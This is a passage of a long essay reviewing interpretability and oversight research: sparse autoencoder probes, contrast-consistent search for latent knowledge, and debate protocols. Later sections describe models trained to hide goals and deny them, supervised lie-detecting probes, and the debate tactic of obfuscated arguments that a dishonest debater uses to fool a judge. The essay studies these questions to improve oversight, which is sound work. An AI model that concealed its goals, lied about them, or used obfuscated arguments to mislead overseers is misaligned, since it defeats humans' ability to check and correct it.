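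They also tested eight datasets in which the test examples differed from the training examples, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent, which a language model had labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent had apparently responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

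Several results at first seemed to favour SAEs. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their SAE probes had beaten the baselines on just 2.2% of datasets. Using the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. The researchers then let the baseline learn which tokens to attend to, and let both methods choose between the last token and the whole prompt. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%, which meant that more than half of the apparent gain had come from a weak baseline.

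Something similar happened with a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to find ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical. A vote by three language models suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. The researchers then found that logistic regression could also spot such errors, but here the latent was still considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

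The researchers also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers had kept revising the method, with much of the work going into more faithful reconstructions, but probes had gained little from it. On Lakatos's test this is a bad sign, although not a decisive one.

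### What DeepMind concluded

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening" but said that these alone would not have made them change course. They also gave weight to parallel studies in which SAEs had done badly at other tasks, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or steering its behaviour. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that ordinary linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts in somewhat artificial settings. The team thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

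The agreement between these studies is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests. Besides the overlap with Kantamneni and colleagues, the study on removing dangerous knowledge shared an author, Arthur Conmy, with the DeepMind post. But the studies tested quite different tasks, so a single mistake in the harmful-intent experiment could not explain all their results.

The team was much less sure why SAEs had failed, which is the problem Duhem described. Perhaps "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of the model's own concepts, so even a perfect SAE might not isolate it. Perhaps these particular SAEs had learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or perhaps SAEs represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe with few latents to pick the right ones. The team guessed that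 several of these explanations were true, and said it had become more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the SAEs of the time did not make better detectors of harmful intent than dense probes did. It is much weaker evidence on whether a future SAE could reveal a model's concepts. The team's decision fit this evidence fairly well. It gave lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs, at least for the short term, and turned to other topics such as comparing models before and after training. It speculated that the field had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs, and thought they were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and might never. But it kept them as a tool, said that others should not necessarily stop, and said it might return to the research if, for example, there were significant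 progress on SAEs' main flaws. It also advised researchers still working on SAEs to study why they fail at practical tasks, and to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error.

A programme manager could reasonably want a team to handle a disappointing result this way. The team had said what success would look like.

### The case for the defence

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks was grateful for the experiments but thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from them. He argued that even if an SAE broke a model's activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, probes using a few of its latents might still not generalise much better than dense probes. He thought the team had actually tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and that this idea could be false regardless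 of how good SAEs are.

If Marks is right, the comparison between sparse and dense probes is nearly inconclusive about the quality of SAEs, because a perfect SAE could have produced the same result. But his objection does not cover the reconstruction experiment. A perfect SAE would have reconstructed the activations without loss, so a dense probe would have scored the same on the reconstructions as on the originals. It scored 0.048 lower, which shows that the SAE had lost something relevant. The latent that missed living rooms in French is also a fault in the SAE itself.

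Nanda replied that the probing work alone had not changed his mind so drastically. He would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but a major gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also thought that researchers who justify SAEs on practical grounds should expect them to help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent.

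Marks wanted a different kind of test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that was supposed to identify professions from biographies but had learned to rely on gender. They removed its dependence on gender by picking out the latents that seemed to represent gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Safety researchers could face a similar problem with a model that may be giving the answer it expects people to believe instead of the one it believes. If the two answers agree in all the available examples, nobody can label the data a probe would need.

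This is probably the best argument for SAEs, because it involves a task that linear probes cannot do. But another simple method, deleting gendered words from the text, soon did well on the biographies. Marks acknowledged that this made him less confident that the approach would work on harder cases, though he still thought the argument was sound in principle.

Simpler methods have also done well in auditing, in which investigators search a model for hidden behaviours or goals. The DeepMind team listed auditing among the few promising uses of SAEs, and Nanda said he was particularly excited about tasks of this sort. But Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in an auditing exercise he had worked on. Later in 2025, Nanda cited in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being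 tested. In that work, adding a direction to the model's activations was more effective than complex methods.

So by the end of 2025 the defenders could still say that SAEs help researchers think of hypotheses, particularly when they don't know what they are looking for. Nanda had said much the same in his exchange with Marks. He was unsure whether this kind of discovery should be the field's central focus, but leaned towards thinking it should.

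### From latents back to neurons

The DeepMind team has since applied the same reasoning to most of its work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which it published in late 2025, describes a move away from trying to completely reverse-engineer models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

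In 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged SAEs on different grounds. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons, which SAEs were supposed to replace, are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Researchers may therefore not need to train an SAE before tracing how a model computes an answer.

In October, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the original evidence for superposition. The cat-and-car neuron, for instance, responds to V-shaped outlines, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. He considered the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimated that roughly 90% have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata works at Goodfire, and *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an SAE that the company had earlier trained on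 a Llama model.

More systematic work followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of what neurons do. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

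If these results hold up, they weaken the main reason for building SAEs. They would show that researchers could often have found the same concepts without an SAE, not that SAEs fail to find them. In Lakatos's terms, superposition was close to the hard core of the SAE programme, and DeepMind's experiment had not challenged it.

Nanda called Cammarata's neuron results interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and said that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Zvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's earlier project interpreted in 2023, although some commentators compared the two. The 1.7% came from an older model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata went back to that model with modern AI tools, he judged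 that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The increase from 1.7% to about 70% is still large, but better tools and a different standard could both have contributed to it.

Readable neurons would not make a whole model readable either. Nanda worries that a neuron with an innocent meaning could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires with others. This may be harder to rule out in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons.

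SAEs remain in wide use for now. Shone and Dunlap list them among the learned features that researchers use to build many of today's interpretability tools, and say that few tools use neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they test neurons on practical tasks, much as DeepMind tested SAEs. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, and steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

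## Contrast-consistent search: a knowledge detector refuted by a proof and an experiment

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model "knows" without labelled answers. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind proved that the property CCS searches for is not unique to knowledge, and showed that in practice the method often found something else. This refutation identified the faulty assumption, whereas DeepMind's later test of autoencoders left it unclear why they failed.

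Burns and colleagues wanted to avoid labels because labels come from people. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and a model that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. A supervised probe fitted on human labels could reproduce the same errors. If a future model represents a fact that no human knows, nobody can write a label for it.

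So the researchers looked for a feature with the logical structure of truth. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they thought few other features in a language model were likely to be consistent in this way.

### How the method works

CCS starts with a list of yes-no questions and turns each into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researchers run the model on each statement and record its activations at the last token.

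The two statements differ in two obvious ways. One ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS normalises the activations: it subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. It then trains a linear probe p to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

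[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term rewards consistency. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9, it should give "No" 0.1. But a probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero, and the penalty for always outputting 0.5 is 0.25. The second term isn't enough alone either, because a probe that always outputs 0 would minimise it.

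To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and picks one answer if the average is above 0.5 and the other if it is below. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test data and reported the better score, although they also described a way to identify the "yes" end without labels in principle.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. It excluded one model from the averages because that model had already been trained on most of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for their bias towards particular answers. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the other two methods. Changing the wording of the prompt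 also affected the accuracy of CCS about half as much as that of direct questioning.

The most promising result came from trying to mislead the models with a series of wrong answers before each question. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what one would hope to see from a method that detects what a model knows regardless of what it outputs. However, most of the other models resisted the wrong answers, so the test gave little evidence of how CCS performs when a model is misled. The researchers also noticed that a series of correct answers affected models in much the same way, so the wrong answers may have lowered accuracy just by making the prompt unusual. They acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on a model that was actively lying.

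They also tried a simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most and ignores consistency. PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, which was a warning sign because it meant the consistency structure that motivated CCS added only about one percentage point.

### Any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-no property. For any property h that is either 1 or 0 for each question, a probe can have p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore has zero loss, and its answers are the values of h.

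For example, suppose we add the word "banana" to two film reviews and "shed" to two others. For each review, x⁺ is the review followed by the claim that it is positive, and x⁻ is the review followed by the claim that it is negative. The table shows the outputs of a probe that tracks the real sentiment and a probe that tracks the added word.

| Review | Added word | Sentiment probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Word probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) |
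|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Positive | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Negative | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Negative | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other 0, so both probes have a loss of zero. But the word probe gets the second and third reviews wrong, so it is no more accurate than random guessing.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem to cover them. You can reverse any probe's answers on any questions you choose by replacing both of its probabilities for each question with one minus their value. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term changes, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. The researchers saw no reason for this bias and used a symmetrical version,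 which is also 0.01 in both cases. With that version, each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of answers to n questions has a probe with the same loss as the original probe.

The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe on a real model's activations can compute them. Burns and colleagues had claimed only that few features *in a language model* would be consistent. A probe that just detected "banana" would give both statements in a pair a probability of 1, and the loss would be 2. The word probe instead has to output 1 for "positive" with "banana" and for "negative" with "shed", and 0 for the other combinations. A linear probe can do that only if the model represents this combination in a suitable direction. The researchers ran experiments to find out whether models do.

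### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two smaller models from Google. In each setting they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tested PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method.

With ordinary prompts about film reviews, all the methods scored well on Chinchilla. The team then added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Sentiment accuracy fell to chance, about 50%. Many CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and PCA and k-means also identified it well.

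Real datasets rarely contain the word "banana" in random places, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose this opinion at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt included examples in which Alice, who disliked capitalism, answered wrongly whenever the topic was a company, but it didn't include her answer for the text being tested. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes did well on other topics but gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, where PCA and k-means mostly gave the right one.

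The researchers also ran a test with no distraction, using questions that invite common misconceptions. CCS did better when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, although such an instruction should not change what the model knows. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, later ran a similar test on Mistral-7B. Logistic regression scored 81% with every version of the prompt, while CCS ranged from 66% to 76% and did worse with the plain prompt. The information was therefore equally available each time, which counts against the possible defence that CCS needs the instruction because it makes the model represent what is true.

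The effects were not universal. One of the smaller models, which Google had trained to follow instructions, resisted the added words better. It followed Alice's opinion clearly only when the prompt repeated it several times, and it did well in the company experiment. Laurito and colleagues confirmed the result with added words, where CCS scored 53% on Mistral-7B. When they added Alice's opinion, CCS scored 56%, but few of the probes had learned her view. Alice's opinion often distracted other models, though less than the DeepMind results suggested. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the company experiment on any of their three models.

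### Why this was stronger than a low score

If the DeepMind team had reported only that CCS scored 55% on a new dataset, supporters of the method could have blamed the choice of layer, the size of the model or the wording of the prompts, or argued that the model didn't know the answers. Any of these replies might have been right, which is Duhem's problem again.

The experiment with added words rules out most of them. CCS had worked on the same reviews before the words were added, and logistic regression could still find the sentiment afterwards (with 94% accuracy in Laurito and colleagues' replication), so the information was there. Training had not failed either, since many of the probes satisfied the loss, but they did so by perfectly separating bananas from sheds instead of positive reviews from negative ones.

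The proof explains why this could happen and why a bigger model, more data or better training would not fix it. These might lower the loss, but a low loss would still not be evidence that the probe had found knowledge. The theorem will still hold for the next generation of models, although benchmark scores may change. The experiments were also needed, because supporters could otherwise have said that linear probes never find these strange features in practice. If there had been only experiments, supporters could have called bananas and sheds a contrived case and tried to patch the method.

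Despite these flaws, CCS would have met a conventional milestone such as "beat the model's own answers by three points on ten datasets", because truth happened to be prominent in those datasets. Farquhar and colleagues therefore proposed sanity checks for later methods, in which researchers add a distracting feature to the prompts and measure how well the probe predicts both that feature and the truth.

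### Which claims the refutation covers

These results clearly refute the claim that a probe has found a model's knowledge if it is consistent across negations. They also refute the broader claim that CCS reliably finds knowledge, at least for the models and prompts tested. Models may still have a readable representation of truth, and the success of logistic regression in these experiments suggests that they often do.

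The hardest case is the methods that might replace CCS. PCA and k-means failed with the added words too, but they do not use the CCS loss, so the theorems do not cover them. Future methods might also use more properties of knowledge than negation. Farquhar and colleagues expected these methods to fail in similar ways, because a capable model can simulate other people. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Those beliefs will tend to be consistent too, so more consistency requirements may not distinguish them from the model's own.

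The experiments support this argument less than they support the rest of the refutation. The DeepMind team acknowledged in a footnote that the probes in the Alice experiment may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The company experiment avoided that problem, but Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce its results.

Burns had anticipated part of the objection in 2022, arguing that only a few other features would satisfy the loss, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that models can represent very many features, including many sets of beliefs, but neither side had counted them. Even with a short list, researchers would need a way to identify the model's knowledge, which is much of the original problem.

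Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the method instead. They sorted the pairs into clusters by their average activations and normalised each cluster separately, so that the "banana" prompts no longer stood apart from the "shed" prompts. This raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% on prompts with the added words, and from 56% to 77% on prompts with Alice's opinion. The change did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and they said it did not address the difference between a model's knowledge and a simulated character's.

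Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the wider class in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS and PCA with newer approaches, including prompts that reuse the model's own earlier answers and probes that learn from labelled easy questions. They asked the model to pick the correct solution to a maths problem, then added a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that these methods follow whatever is most prominent.

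In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. The answers of nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining many probes helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues did not test every method, so they have not refuted the whole class. But the problem extends beyond consistency losses, because probes trained on easy labelled questions had it too.

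### What came after

Some later work was more encouraging for label-free methods. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) built a testbed of models trained to give untrue answers in certain contexts. Probes on the models' middle layers, both supervised and unsupervised, generalised well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can easily predict from one another. It scored 77.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 67.0% for CCS, and 90.9% on a test of common misconceptions, compared with 63.0%. These are large gains, but CCS had also looked good on standard benchmarks.

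Researchers still study CCS and use it as a baseline. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reworked its mathematics and accepted that any yes-no feature should be consistent in the same way. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still described CCS as extracting "latent factual beliefs". *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when models make things up, includes CCS but uses labels to decide what each end of the CCS scale means.

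Much lie-detection research has meanwhile gone into supervised probes, with mixed results. Cooney and Africa re-examined a probe from Apollo Research that had reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%. They then tested several detectors on models trained to conceal a behaviour or belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities had scored 0.81–0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, but only 0.50–0.65 on the trained models.

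The probes Hollinsworth and colleagues trained did better, with an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models that denied having a hidden goal. But a much simpler method did about as well on the typical model. It asks the model whether it lied and compares how likely the model is to admit it with how likely it is to deny it.

The researchers trained these probes on lies that the transcript exposes, but the probes also detected many lies that no reader could have spotted. This is close to what Burns and colleagues wanted, though it relies on labels for the easier cases. The limits of such probes are hard to test because, as Smith and colleagues argue, researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

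It is also still unclear whose beliefs a supervised probe detects. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. With business customers, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. With users of the free service, for whom the model behaved normally, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal, in which case the probe was right not to flag the denials.

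## Debate as an oversight method: conflicting experiments and an obstacle in theory

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way, rewarding whichever debater the judge picks. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than truths, so that systems trained to win would learn to be truthful even on questions the judge could not answer alone. The results on debate still conflict after eight years of experiments and theorems, whereas a proof and a few experiments largely settled the case of CCS.

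### How debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the change, and a second AI claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check the version number, without understanding the whole program.

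Irving and colleagues made this more precise with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished proof of reasonable length can handle the problems in a class called NP. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check, however hard it was to find. But a full proof that White can force a win from some position in a board game would have to list a good reply to everything Black might do, and the list quickly becomes too long to read. The judge could instead have two perfect players play the position once and see who wins. In the same way, debate between perfect players lets a judge answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes many such games and that researchers believe to be much larger than NP. A later theoretical result, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), adds that the judge needs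 to inspect very little of the transcript.

The guarantee depends on perfect play and a judge who can reliably decide the last small question. The 2018 paper did not test either condition with people. In its one experiment, two programs competed to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each picture. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

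### The same questions, opposite results

Researchers at New York University and their colleagues then tested debate on people, using hard questions about short stories from the QuALITY dataset. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges one prepared argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. A few months later, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Neither version helped the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge and debaters talk to each other, and found a clear benefit.

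| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Interactive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 online crowdworkers | 16 freelancers, the better half of a pilot group | 19 people, mostly from a university debate team, who also served as debaters |
| Exchange | One prepared argument per side | Prepared arguments, then counter-arguments | Back and forth, with questions from the judge; 2.7 rounds on average |
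| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only the passages that debaters quoted |
| Incentives | $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if correct | Rewards for correct answers, and for abstaining when unsure | Hourly pay, and a leaderboard that rewarded accurate confidence and short debates |
| Comparison | The story and selected quotations, without arguments | The story and selected quotations, without arguments | A single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time |
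| Accuracy with debate | No improvement | 72.2% | 84% |
| Accuracy in the comparison | Judges did best here | 74.8% | 74% |

The two-turn figures count abstentions as neither right nor wrong, and come from judges who had only a mild incentive to abstain. If we ignore abstentions, judges were right 78% of the time with arguments and 81% without. When the researchers encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, both figures were 83%.

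Interaction may have made the difference, but the studies also compared debate with different alternatives. In 2022 the judges could look at the story, so debate had to beat reading it themselves with the useful passages already marked. In 2023 the judges could not see the story, and debate had to beat listening to one expert who might be lying. Debate could fail the first comparison and pass the second. The second is closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, in which the supervisor cannot check the evidence alone.

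The 2023 study also had no condition in which judges saw the quotations without the arguments, the condition in which the 2022 crowdworkers had done best. Good quotations might account for some of the 84%. They probably don't account for all of it, because the single advisers quoted more of the story per round than the debaters did, but their judges were still less accurate. The difference between 84% and 74% only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the researchers added the comparison with a single adviser four months after they began collecting debates.

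Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then a leading model, in place of the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time with two AI debaters and 80% with a single AI adviser, so debate gave no benefit. GPT-4 seems to have been too bad at lying for the test to be informative, since judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). By contrast, skilled human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. As the experts became more skilled, accuracy rose in debate and fell with a single adviser. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, but it is based on only two levels of skill.

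### What the first result justified

On its own, the one-turn study supports the useful conclusion that prepared arguments do not help hurried readers who already have the text, but it is inconclusive about debate. Nobody in the experiment could reply to anyone else, so a null result would have been fairly likely even if debate worked as Irving and colleagues hoped. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the study was "not strong evidence" against the approach and suggested that debate might need several turns.

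The two-turn study deserved more weight because it tested that suggestion, with better judges and more time. The arguments were also competently written, with an average quality score above 7 out of 10. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones. After this second failure, a manager could reasonably have stopped paying for prepared arguments about short stories.

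Ending all work on debate after the two-turn study would have been a mistake. The study appeared in October 2022, the same autumn the New York group was piloting its interactive version. A go/no-go milestone of "debate improves accuracy on QuALITY" would have ended the work just before its best result.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Debate had already run into a deeper problem. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest side kept finding tricks, and the researchers changed the rules repeatedly in response. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, for instance, the researchers added a rule letting opponents cross-examine a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. But they could not stop one trick, which they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater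 makes a long argument that contains a few false steps, without knowing which steps they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps either.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose that the dishonest debater nonetheless claims that it is prime, and argues as follows:

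1. It has no factors below some number X.
2. It has no factors above X.

At least one of these statements is false, and both debaters know it. But the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are, and nobody is known to have found them. The dishonest debater can split any statement the debate turns to into smaller ranges. Even if the debate ended with only a million ranges, two of which contained a factor, a random check would have a 1 in 500,000 chance of exposing the lie.

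The honest debater can respond with a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater then says that this proof must contain a mistake, but that it is hard to say where. The two sides look much the same to the judge, because each has offered a long argument and says the other's contains an error it cannot locate, and every step the judge checks turns out to be fine.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. But they worried because they could apparently build arguments of the same form for every physics question they were studying. To build one, the debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, asserts it, and repeats. If the claims are independent and the answer is wrong, the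 chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can then rely on several false assumptions without knowing which ones they are.

This was a useful negative result. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything for which a human-understandable argument exists, however long. They gave up this hope, but thought a judge could still trust an argument that is short enough to check, or one robust enough that its conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. They also identified the faulty assumption, which Duhem's problem usually makes difficult. The original theorem had assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always find the flaw in an argument.

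Unlike the refutation of CCS, the post did not include a proof. Barnes and Christiano said they saw no way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but someone else might still find one. The worry was not entirely new, since Irving and others had raised it in theory years before. But the experiments showed that the problem comes up in ordinary-language debates, and the post described it precisely enough that a later researcher could try to design a protocol without it. The reading comprehension studies gave such a researcher much less to work with.

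### How prover-estimator debate tries to remove the obstacle

An early response was to make the debaters write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail for a human to judge. This avoids obfuscation, but much of debate's appeal was that nobody would have to write everything out.

Brown-Cohen and Irving, with Georgios Piliouras, published a different solution in 2025. In the older rules, the honest critic had to pick out the false step. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, puts that burden on the debater who made the argument. It works like this:

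1. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice earns a reward in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she has named its direction correctly. Otherwise she pays.

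Suppose that Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice can't exploit a flaw she can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, with computing power comparable to hers in a technical sense, can always produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. However, the bound on the computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims at each step. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

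Ensuring that an honest Alice can win is harder. Bob can now attack a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims, and a delicate argument will not survive that. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims create only small doubts about the conclusion.

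Suppose a drug is judged to work if most studies favour it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, one bad study is enough, and ρ is 50. For a proof of 100 steps in which every step must hold, ρ is 100. Long chains of reasoning in which everything depends on everything else are therefore the worst case, and Barnes and Christiano's honest debaters often had to rely on them.

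If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, Alice loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, and argue that a conclusion is suspect anyway if it depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. The protocol also assumes that an honest Alice knows whether each subclaim she uses is true.

### What the repair leaves unsolved

The first preprint of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as authors. A funder who had marked the problem as solved in the summer of 2025 would have relied on a faulty proof, although the corrected result is similar.

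*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol to other safety researchers. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. Another commenter, Jacob Pfau, asked why not, given that a dishonest debater could no longer win by obfuscating. Barnes answered that this had never been the main difficulty, because a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty, she said, is doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and fragile, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples.

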